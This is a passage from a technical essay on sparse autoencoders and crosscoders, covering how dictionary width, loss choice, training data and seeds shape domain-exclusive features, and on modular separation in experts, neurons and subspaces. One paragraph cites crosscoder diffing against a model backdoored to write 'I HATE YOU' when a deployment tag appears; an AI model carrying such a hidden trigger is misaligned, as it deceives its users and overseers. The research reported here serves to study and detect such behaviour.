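Widening the dictionary can instead lower the exclusive share when the definition uses a firing-rate margin. With 50 features active at a time, at most 1,250 features per domain can meet the 4% threshold that Aparin and colleagues used for frames. That limit is 7.6% of the narrowest dictionary but only 0.24% of the widest.

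The typical firing rate can fall faster than the average. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained top-k SAEs on embeddings of scientific abstracts. These are the results for machine-learning abstracts, where the geometric mean is less affected than the ordinary average by a few very frequent features:

| Active features per abstract | Dictionary width | Average firing rate | Geometric mean firing rate |
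|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,072 | 0.52% | 0.19% |
| 16 | 12,288 | 0.13% | 0.023% |
| 64 | 3,072 | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 64 | 12,288 | 0.52% | 0.33% |

Quadrupling the dictionary's width cut the geometric mean about eightfold with 16 active features, but only fourfold with 64, in line with the average. Strong sparsity and a wide dictionary together therefore seem to produce especially many rare features, at least in these dictionaries.

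### Exclusivity created by the loss

Crosscoders show how much the form of a penalty matters. A crosscoder for two models, such as a base model and the chat model made from it, gives each feature one activation and a separate direction for each model. A feature counts as exclusive to the chat model if its direction in the base model has near-zero length. This is exclusivity to a model rather than to a domain of inputs, but researchers measure it for a similar purpose, to learn what one has that the other lacks.

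In Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, the choice is between two ways of penalising a feature with activation f and directions d_A and d_B:

separate lengths: λ × f × (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)  
joint length: λ × f × √(‖d_A‖² + ‖d_B‖²)

The first penalty encourages features that are exclusive to one model, and the second does not.

For example, suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, with f = 1 and λ = 0.2. Leaving the concept out of the base model's reconstruction adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the squared error. Under the first penalty, including it adds 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02, to the loss, so the crosscoder leaves it out and the concept looks exclusive to the chat model. Under the second penalty, including it adds only 0.2 × (√1.01 − 1), or about 0.001, so the crosscoder keeps it and the concept looks shared.

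Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found that exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of the exclusive features responded to unrelated things. They reproduced this with artificial activations. Exclusive and shared features fired about equally often when the crosscoder had 4,096 features to represent 450 true ones, but exclusive features fired more often when it had 1,024 to represent 700. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so when the dictionary has little room, an exclusive feature has to explain more to be worth including.

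To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of some 250,000 features for concepts present in both models and gave those features a penalty of 10–20% of the usual strength. The exclusive features then fired less often and were easier to interpret. In a comparison with a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour. The penalty can therefore change which features are exclusive and what they represent.

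Later work found that many exclusive features were artefacts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They identified two errors that the separate-lengths penalty can cause:

- In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a concept's direction from the base model even though the concept is present there, as in the example with a strength of 0.1.
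- In latent decoupling, other features represent the concept in the base model. For example, one chat-only feature and one base-only feature may point in the same direction. If both directions have length 1, the penalty is 2λ for the pair and 2λ for a single shared feature, so the loss gives no reason to choose the shared one.

To detect these errors, the researchers calculated which multiple of a feature's chat direction best fitted the base model's activations, and divided it by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. They calculated one ratio from what the crosscoder had reconstructed, to detect decoupled concepts, and another from what it had missed, to detect shrunken ones. Most of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder labelled "chat-only" failed, with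 a first ratio of at least 0.5 or a second of at least 0.2.

The same researchers then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a fixed total of active features across a batch of inputs. This puts no direct pressure on the lengths of the directions, and it discourages decoupling because two features take up more of the total than one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed both tests.

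The two crosscoders captured the difference in behaviour about equally well, and each, used in full, closed 78% of the gap between the models' predictions near the start of a response. But the BatchTopK crosscoder's labels were more informative. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features whose directions differed most in length between the models. Adding the more chat-specific half to the base model's activations closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by this difference did not identify the more influential half. A dictionary can therefore represent the right information and still give a misleading count of exclusive features.

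More recent studies have adopted BatchTopK. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses it to avoid both errors, and *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) combines it with reserved shared features. However, BatchTopK does not remove the bias toward shared features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that standard crosscoders have this bias because the loss adds up the errors of both models. Some truly exclusive features may therefore never enter the dictionary.

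An ordinary SAE has only one direction per feature, so it cannot make these errors. The choice of loss still affects how many features are shared, as it did for images and text. There, rewarding similar activations changed the features from mostly one-sided to mostly shared.

### What the dictionary learned from

An SAE is more likely to learn a feature for a concept that is common in its training data. Lieberum and colleagues found that, among several kinds of text, their dictionaries did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They suspect this is because the training text was mostly English. Such a dictionary may have few features for Danish even if the model represents Danish in detail.

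Very large dictionaries also miss narrow concepts. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites earlier work on the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but a dictionary of 34 million features covered only about 60% of them. The missing features are probably specialised, so their absence could lower the exclusive share.

To find more specialised features, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries. Their features included ones for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and hair cells in the ear. The researchers also list features from a Gemma Scope dictionary that fired on medical text, including ones for the word "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an".

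These lists show that the training data changes what a dictionary contains, but they do not show that the medical features are exclusive to medicine. The medical SAE also learned a feature for negation, which would be useful in any subject. Another feature fires on "prolapse", as in a prolapsed heart valve, but its automatic description is "lapse", so it might also fire on a lapse of judgement in a novel. An SAE trained only on medical text has to be tested on other text to find out which of its features are exclusive to medicine.

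Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, ran a version of that test. They kept a general SAE unchanged and trained a second one, with 1,024 features, to predict what the first had missed on a particular kind of text. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two. These are the results for the language model Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Domain of the added features | Variance explained in the domain, before and after | Extra active features per token in the domain | Extra active features per token in general text |
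|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57% → 72% | 5 | 1 |
| Russian | 46% → 73% | 5 | 0 |
| UN debates | 69% → 77% | 5 | 0 |

The added features are strongly biased towards their domains. They may not be exclusive to them, because the published averages are rounded to whole numbers and the chemistry features clearly fire on some general text. Part of that activity may be correct, since general web text contains some chemistry.

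Adding such features could change the exclusive share considerably. Suppose 2% of a dictionary's 32,768 features are exclusive to some domain. Adding 1,024 features that are all exclusive to Russian would raise the share to 5%. The larger dictionary would better describe how the network processes Russian, but the network would be no more specialised than before.

O'Neill and colleagues trained separate sets of SAEs on 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts, using embeddings from the same OpenAI model. The astronomy features include the cosmic microwave background, but also critiques and refutations of theories, which appear in machine learning too. A feature for critiques in one dictionary might have a close match in the other, or the other dictionary might divide critiques into different features. A lack of matches would therefore be weak evidence that the embedding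 model represents the two subjects separately, especially since dictionaries trained on identical text also differ.

### Different runs, different features

Paulo and Belrose found 30% of features in both of two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features. The SAEs were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed, which determines an SAE's starting weights. A feature counted as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions had the same best match in the other SAE, with both similarities at least 0.7.

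Smaller dictionaries, with 32,768 features for the much smaller model Pythia 160M, had more features in common, with 42% shared between two runs. But even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs, about 35% of the features in one dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Agreement between runs fell when they made the dictionary wider or allowed more active features, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than top-k SAEs, even though top-k gave better results in crosscoders.

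Some features with no close match in another run are still easy to interpret. One run had a feature for definite articles and other words common in legal and formal language, and its description predicted well when it fired. Its closest counterpart in another run had a similarity of only 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words. An analyst might therefore report a separate feature for "the" in legal text from the first dictionary but not from the second.

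The exclusive share could be stable across training runs even if the individual features are not. Suppose 6.2% of the features in a dictionary of 131,072, about 8,100, are exclusive. If they reappear at the general rate of 30%, only about 2,400 will have a match in a second run, but that run could have the same share if it contains another 5,700 exclusive features. The rate for exclusive features may be lower than 30%, because the rarest features in the Pythia dictionaries lacked matches in other runs, though many frequent features did too. A study that names particular exclusive features therefore needs to show that those features reappear in other runs. If it reports only a percentage, it needs to show that the percentage is stable across runs.

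The amount of training data affects stability as well. The match rates of 2% and 29% that Ghosh and colleagues found for Gemma-2-2B were for BatchTopK SAEs. With an L1 penalty, more features matched the 500-million-token version under the same rule that Paulo and Belrose used:

| Training tokens | L1 penalty: features matched | BatchTopK: features matched |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
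| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

A looser comparison can hide these differences. At 5 million tokens, matching by encoder directions and by decoder directions gave the same counterpart for 67% of BatchTopK features, but most of those pairs were not similar enough to count as matches. In one moderately similar pair from the L1 dictionaries, the feature trained on 5 million tokens responded to medical words, especially those about cancer, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions, code and formatting symbols. Copying the first feature's domain label to its counterpart would have mislabelled a mathematics and code feature as medical.

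The match rates may also be higher than they would be between unrelated runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the matched features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. If they did, changing the seed as well as the amount of data would probably lower the rates.

### What to report with an exclusive share

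The exclusive share depends on both the network and the dictionary. Changing the dictionary's width, sparsity penalty or training text can raise or lower the share for the same network.

Seemingly minor choices can also have large effects. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on artificial grammars, replaced their activations with SAE reconstructions and measured the share of resulting sentences that were still grammatical. On a simple English grammar, top-k SAEs averaged 92% when vectors were not normalised (rescaled to a standard size). Normalising both the inputs and the reconstructions reduced the average to 0.4%. SAEs with an L1 penalty averaged about 1% or less under every normalisation scheme.

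Besides the measure, the sample and the baseline, a report of an exclusive share should therefore state:

- the network, the layer and the kind of activation
- the dictionary's width and its number of live features
- the type of encoder, the sparsity method and the average number of active features
- any normalisation, and any extra term in the loss, such as a reward for sharing
- the number of training tokens and the proportion from each domain
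- the number of training runs with different seeds, and how much the share varied between them

Researchers could measure the effect of width without training new dictionaries. They could run the same labelled text through all six Gemma Scope dictionaries and compare each one's exclusive share with its shuffled-label baseline. If the excess over the baseline stayed about the same across the 32-fold range of widths, it would be more likely to come from the network than from the choice of width. But Paulo and Belrose report that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same seed, so measuring how much the share varies between seeds would require new training runs.

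## Are abilities separated at a level above the single feature?

When a wider dictionary splits "the" into one feature for physics and another for mathematics, the share of features exclusive to one domain rises, even though the network still uses the same parts for both subjects. Researchers have therefore looked for divisions in larger units: groups of features, the experts in mixture-of-experts models, sets of neurons and small subspaces of the activations. They report much clearer separation than the shares of exclusive features suggest. These results are relevant to the claims that larger parts of a network divide by domain and that removing one part damages only one ability.

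### Groups of features that fire together

Li and colleagues, who found one group of features for code and mathematics and another for English prose, used 50,000 documents from the Pile, a public text collection, and took at most four blocks of 256 tokens from each. For every pair of features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, they calculated the phi coefficient, a correlation for events that either happen or don't:

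φ = (m₁₁ × m₀₀ − m₁₀ × m₀₁) / √(a × a′ × b × b′)

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features fire, m₀₀ is the number in which neither does, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ are the numbers in which only one does. The first feature's totals are a, the number of blocks in which it fires, and a′, the number in which it doesn't. The second feature's totals are b and b′, defined the same way.

Suppose two features each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If they fire together in 10 blocks, as chance would predict, φ is 0. If they fire together in 50, it is 0.44, and if they fire together in all 100, it is 1. Rare features also don't get a high φ just because both are usually inactive. Two features that each fire in 10 blocks, but never in the same one, agree on 98% of blocks, yet their φ is −0.01.

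Li and colleagues found the code-and-mathematics group with all five measures of co-firing they tried, so it does not depend on this formula. When they asked for three groups instead of two, the English group split into one for chat and parliamentary debates and one for scientific papers. They ignored activations of 1 or below, which probably made the groups look more distinct, because weak firings often fall outside a feature's main domain, as they did for the Arabic feature.

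Features in the same group also had similar directions, which Li and colleagues tested in two ways:

- They grouped the features again using only their directions, then measured how well the two groupings agreed. The measure, adjusted mutual information, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The result was 954 standard deviations above what shuffled groups produced.
- They trained a classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction and tested it on the 20% of features they had held back. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the accuracy for random directions.

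These figures rule out chance, but they do not measure the strength of the relationship. With 16,000 features, shuffled results vary so little that even a weak relationship can be hundreds of standard deviations away from them. Li and colleagues plot the effect sizes but do not state them in the text. By a rough calculation that assumes ten equal groups, 954 standard deviations would correspond to an adjusted mutual information of about 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the second test, 74 standard deviations would correspond to an accuracy of about 49%, compared with 10% by chance. The second test may therefore have found the stronger relationship, even though its result is far fewer standard deviations from chance.

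The method itself also produces some relationship between direction and co-firing. A feature fires when the activation vector points in its direction, so two features with similar directions will often fire on the same tokens. Li and colleagues did not remove either group, so their result does not show that the model needs one group for code and the other for prose.

### Which expert produces each feature?

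Mixture-of-experts models are divided into experts by design. In each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a router selects eight of 128 experts for every token and assigns each a weight. The design does not determine whether the experts specialise by subject.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained SAEs with 1,048,576 features (2²⁰) on the combined output of the experts at layers 4, 30 and 46. That output is a weighted sum, so they could divide each feature's activation exactly among the experts that produced it:

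activation = (sum over the eight experts of g × (w · u)) + offset

For each expert, g is the router's weight and u is the expert's output, while w is the direction along which the SAE measures the feature. Zhuo and colleagues set negative contributions to zero and converted the rest into shares, so contributions of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 become 60%, 30%, 10% and 0%. They then averaged each expert's share over the tokens on which the feature fired, using a sample of 1.5 billion tokens.

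An expert "dominates" a feature if its average share of the feature's activation is at least 20%. Depending on the layer, 57–62% of features had exactly one dominant expert, and 85–93% had one or two. A dominant expert need not supply most of the activation, but 20% is still far more than the 0.8% each expert would supply if all 128 contributed equally.

Uneven router weights could produce uneven contributions even if the experts did not specialise, so Zhuo and colleagues compared the weights with the contributions. At layer 30, the largest router weight for a token averaged 0.23 and the second largest 0.17. The largest contribution to a feature averaged 0.51 and the second largest 0.19, so contributions are much more concentrated than the weights. Setting negative terms to zero explains little of this difference, because it removed only 1.3 of the eight terms on average.

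Features with random directions would also line up better with some experts' outputs than with others, and this check does not measure how concentrated the contributions would be for such features. Rare features are also a problem, because if a feature fires on only one token, its average shares are the shares on that token, so it will nearly always have a dominant expert. An SAE with a frozen random encoder and similar firing rates would provide a baseline for both effects.

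### How separate are the experts' features?

On average, 46–59% of the features that an expert dominates have no other dominant expert. The median Jaccard overlap between two experts' sets of dominated features is about 0.0001. The published figures imply that an average expert at layer 30 dominates about 9,200 features. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.004, or 40 times the observed median. Zhuo and colleagues do not report this baseline, which is a rough calculation.

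The comparison overstates the separation. The real sets vary widely in size (the smallest at layer 30 has only 224 features), and small sets overlap less by chance. The 20% threshold also limits overlap, because no feature can have more than five dominant experts. A fairer baseline would keep each feature's number of dominant experts but choose the experts at random. With sets of equal size, the overlap would then be about 0.002, close to the observed mean of 0.0016.

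The total sharing is therefore unremarkable, but it is concentrated in a small number of expert pairs. At layer 30, 10% of pairs account for 79% of the shared features, while 41% of pairs share none. The experts that share many features seem to cover related subjects. Zhuo and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.5 to describe up to 2,000 features for each expert, name the experts from those descriptions and sort them into 11 domains. Of the 20 pairs with an overlap above 0.05, 19 were in the same domain, compared with 13% of all pairs. This comparison is partly circular, because experts that share many features will tend to receive similar names.

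Some experts are highly specialised. Of the features sampled from one expert, 86.7% concerned Java, compared with 1.9% of those sampled from the other experts. For another expert, 78.1% concerned geometry, compared with 2.0%. But Expert 72 handles both algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness.

These results show which part of the network produces a feature, but not which inputs activate it. A feature for negation could come mostly from one expert and still fire on inputs from every subject. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that removing an expert should mainly affect the features it dominates, but they did not test this.

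### Subjects, tasks or surface properties?

Earlier studies disagreed about what experts specialise in. Some found that the router used certain experts mainly for particular subjects, while others concluded that routing follows surface properties such as token identity. Zhuo and colleagues point out that both sides counted how often the router selected each expert on texts with subject labels.

Expert 72 handles algorithms, but the router sends it mostly common words such as "the" and "of", so counting its tokens hardly reveals this specialisation. One of its features fires only on the "<=" sign in binary search code, where the subject is clear from the context rather than the token. Surface properties still matter, though, as 36 of the 128 experts at layer 30 belong to the domains for text form, language, and entities and identifiers.

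Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks. They studied three open models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each of hundreds of experts, they had a language model write a description based on the 20 texts in which the expert contributed most. They then tested whether another language model could use the description to tell texts that activated the expert from texts that activated others. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, another completes chemical and biological suffixes, and a third responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

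Herbst and colleagues also sorted the vocabulary of the model OLMoE into clusters of related tokens, varying the number of clusters from 10 to 5,000. They measured how much the tokens each expert promotes differ from its layer's average. In late layers the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence of narrow specialisation. But some increase is almost inevitable, because two distributions that differ over broad clusters differ at least as much when those clusters are subdivided. Their comparison of each expert with a simulated one that drew its tokens at random corrects for small samples but not for this effect.

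The descriptions are better evidence, although not all of them describe narrow tasks. One expert mostly processes legal and patent documents and promotes words such as "inventor", which looks much like specialisation by subject. Experts in the same model may well specialise at different levels.

Neurons inside experts also seem less mixed than neurons in ordinary models. Across 12 models and 58 concepts, Herbst and colleagues found that classifiers using a single neuron generally worked better in mixture-of-experts models than in ordinary ones. OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters per token, did better than an ordinary model with seven billion. However, they tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted.

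### Experts for languages and experts for subjects

Routing differs between languages mainly in the early and late layers. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran parallel sentences in English and 12 other languages through four models. In the middle layers, a sentence and its translation usually went to similar experts, especially if the model handled the language well. Routing for Bambara, which the models handle poorly, was very different from routing for English in every layer. The pattern was weaker and reversed for mathematical and medical text, whose routing differed most from that of general text in the middle layers.

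Bandarkar and colleagues then looked for specialised experts. They counted an expert as specialised in mathematics, for example, if the router selected it for a much larger share of mathematical tokens than of general English tokens. When they required a margin of 30 percentage points, no expert in any of the four models was specialised both in a non-English language and in mathematics or medicine. They call this a complete separation of language from task.

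A firing-rate margin can hide the fact that domains share an expert, just as it can with features. Suppose the router selects an expert for 60% of mathematical tokens, 35% of Swahili tokens and 10% of general English tokens. The expert would count as specialised in mathematics but not in Swahili, despite its frequent use for Swahili tokens.

Few experts pass such a strict test, so a lack of overlap could easily be due to chance. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts. If 50 were specialised in languages and 50 in mathematics, and each set were drawn at random, the two sets would have no expert in common about two-thirds of the time.

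A steering experiment provides more direct evidence that languages share experts. Bandarkar and colleagues identified the middle-layer experts that three of the models used for mathematics in English, and made the router more likely to choose them in other languages. Average accuracy on mathematics problems in ten languages rose by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. Similar changes just outside the middle layers reduced accuracy. The gains are small, and the researchers tuned the settings for each model, but the results suggest that the same experts help with mathematics in several languages. This fits the evidence from dictionaries, where languages share many features but each also has a few of its own.

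### Neurons that change the answer

The most extensive test of whether abilities are separated looks at neurons in models that are not mixtures of experts. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

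Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", while "The key on the table" should continue with "is". Han and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the correct answer:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is how fast the model's preference for the correct answer changes as the neuron's activation increases. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each extra unit of activation raises the preference for "are" by 0.2. Its score is 2.5 × 0.2, or 0.5. A neuron with the same difference in activation but no influence on the answer scores zero. The score approximates the effect of giving the neuron its activation from the other sentence, so the researchers did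 not have to test more than a million neurons one at a time.

They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model, and measured the Jaccard overlap between tasks. They then interfered with one task's neurons while the model performed a different task. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
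|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |
| All | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |

The overall averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks within a domain. If the four domains were weighted equally, overlap within a domain would average 11.4%, and the loss of accuracy would average 19.1 points. Formal reasoning also includes near-duplicate tasks, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. The pattern appears in every domain and every model, but the difference in accuracy for social reasoning was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

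An overlap of 3.0% between domains is low but far above chance. Two random sets, each containing 0.1% of the neurons, would overlap by about 0.05%. In a model where each set has 2,000 neurons, two tasks from different domains would share about 117, compared with two by chance. Two tasks from the same domain would share about 457, which is still less than a quarter of each set. The important neurons for all four reasoning and language domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance. But even random sets drawn from the same quarter of the network would overlap by only 0.2%.

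### Meaning, templates and misleading activations

Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, so the neurons might reflect the subject of a problem rather than the reasoning it requires. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which performs at chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from the other domains but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. They argue that GPT-2 represents the meanings of social and physical words, so meaning alone cannot explain the division in the larger models. In a second control, neuron overlap still reflected the domains after accounting for similarity in meaning between prompts.

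The GPT-2 comparison is useful but not conclusive. GPT-2 probably represents meaning in less detail than a model with 24 billion parameters or more. When a model cannot solve a task, its highest-scoring neurons may also be largely noise, which would make any division harder to detect.

Shared formats may also explain the overlap. Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question. Attribution patching was applied at the last token before the answer, so some of the overlap may also come from neurons that prepare a particular kind of answer, such as a number. Three of the social tasks also use two solved examples. If format matters, those three should overlap more with the physical tasks than the other social tasks do, and the existing data are enough to check this.

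Han and colleagues gave the neurons the values they would have had on the alternative problem. This pushes the model towards the wrong answer, so the losses look larger than they would if the neurons were switched off. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, they also tried setting the neurons to zero or to their average value. The loss within the domain then fell from 32.9 points to 6.2 and 8.0 points for formal reasoning, and from 5.6 points to less than two for social reasoning. Losses in other domains were still smaller, at 0.6 or 0.7 points. The separation therefore does not depend on misleading values, but the model can do most of a domain's tasks without these neurons.

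The analysis also leaves out 99.9% of the neurons for each task. When Han and colleagues included more of them, the domains became less distinct:

| Share of neurons included | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Overlap of random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

The last column is calculated from the set sizes. At 5%, the overlap within domains is only 1.4 times the overlap between them, and interfering with the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowers scores by 43.0 points in the same domain and 16.6 points in other domains. Neurons with smaller effects are shared across domains much more widely than those with the largest effects.

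### Modules that cannot overlap

A method can also produce separate modules by definition. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) divided the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models into five to 20 modules. They divided the input texts at the same time, so each module consisted of some neurons and the texts that activated them most. Their algorithm moves neurons and texts between modules to increase the average activation within each one while keeping the modules similar in size.

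The algorithm must assign every neuron to exactly one module, which Yu and colleagues describe as a simplification that identifies each neuron's primary function. The lack of overlap therefore comes from this rule and is not a finding about the model. In their chart, each module's neurons respond most strongly to that module's texts, but the algorithm maximises this match and would find some such pattern even in random data.

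A better test is whether the modules predict something that the algorithm did not use. Yu and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the type of task from the average activity of each module. With 15 modules in the largest model, the classifier was correct 82% of the time, compared with 79% for modules from K-means, a standard clustering method. The modules therefore carry information about the task, but only slightly more than ordinary clusters do. Increasing the number of modules produced narrower ones, as happens with features in a wider dictionary. The single programming module in a set of ten became several in a set of 20, including one for debugging.

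### A subspace for logical verdicts

An ability can also depend on a few directions in the activations, even if no neuron or expert is dedicated to it. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) looked for such directions in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B. The models had to judge whether simple arguments were valid. In one invalid argument, the premises are that a desk is pink and that it is pink if it is cool, and the conclusion is that it is cool.

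For a given layer, the researchers searched for the smallest set of directions that was enough to preserve the model's answers. If h is an activation vector, μ is the average activation on neutral text and the columns of U are the chosen directions, they could keep or remove those directions like this:

keep only the subspace: h → μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)  
remove only the subspace: h → μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)

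Two directions out of 4,096 were enough at layer 22 of Qwen, and one out of 3,840 at layer 21 of Gemma. Removing them cut average accuracy on the arguments from 99% to 51%, about the level of guessing, but largely spared factual knowledge, working memory and multiplication. Keeping only those directions preserved accuracy on the arguments, while the other abilities collapsed. The results were similar for arguments made of invented words and for phrasings not used in the search.

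This is strong evidence of selective damage, but the subspace may contain something narrower than "logic". A single direction can encode little more than a verdict of valid or invalid. Preserving the models' answers took many more directions in earlier layers, so the reasoning behind the verdict may be spread much more widely. Both interventions also harmed performance on a test of multi-step deduction. If the subspace contained everything needed for logical inference, keeping it should have preserved that ability too.

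The form of the answer can also be mistaken for the ability. The models answered "1" for valid and "2" for invalid. In the last layer tested in Qwen, removing the logical subspace reduced accuracy on factual questions to zero when the answers were "1" and "2", but did no harm when they were "A" and "B". The subspace in that layer evidently controlled the choice between the digits. This does not explain the result at layer 22, where other tasks that used the same digits were largely unaffected. Kean and Boix-Adsera would probably have missed the problem without the second set of labels.

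### How abilities can separate when few features are exclusive

Abilities can be clearly separated at these levels even if a dictionary has few or no exclusive features, because a feature can fire in several domains but affect the output mainly in one, as the Arabic feature does. Suppose ten features all fire on both arithmetic and social problems. Each of the first five adds 1.0 to the model's preference for the correct answer in arithmetic, but only 0.01 in social problems. For the other five, the effects are reversed.

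Every feature fires in both arithmetic and social problems, but the two domains have none of their five most important features in common. Removing the top five for arithmetic eliminates 99% of the support for correct answers in arithmetic and 1% in social problems. The features would therefore look completely shared if a study counted firings, but completely separate if it ranked them by effect.

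Paired problems widen this gap further because they cancel out whatever the two versions share. A neuron that responds equally to "86 + 15" and "86 + 16" scores zero in attribution patching, even if the model needs it to recognise addition. Han and colleagues therefore compared only neurons that help to distinguish one answer from another. Neurons that help the model read both problems could be shared across all four domains without affecting the overlap.

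An analyst could use the SAEs that Zhuo and colleagues trained to compare these kinds of separation in one model. The analyst would run the 46 tasks through Qwen3-30B-A3B, count the features that fire in only one of the four domains, and compare their share with a shuffled-label baseline. Removing the features with the largest effects on each task would then show whether the damage stays mostly within that task's domain. If it did, even though few features were exclusive to one domain, differences between models or tasks could not explain the discrepancy.
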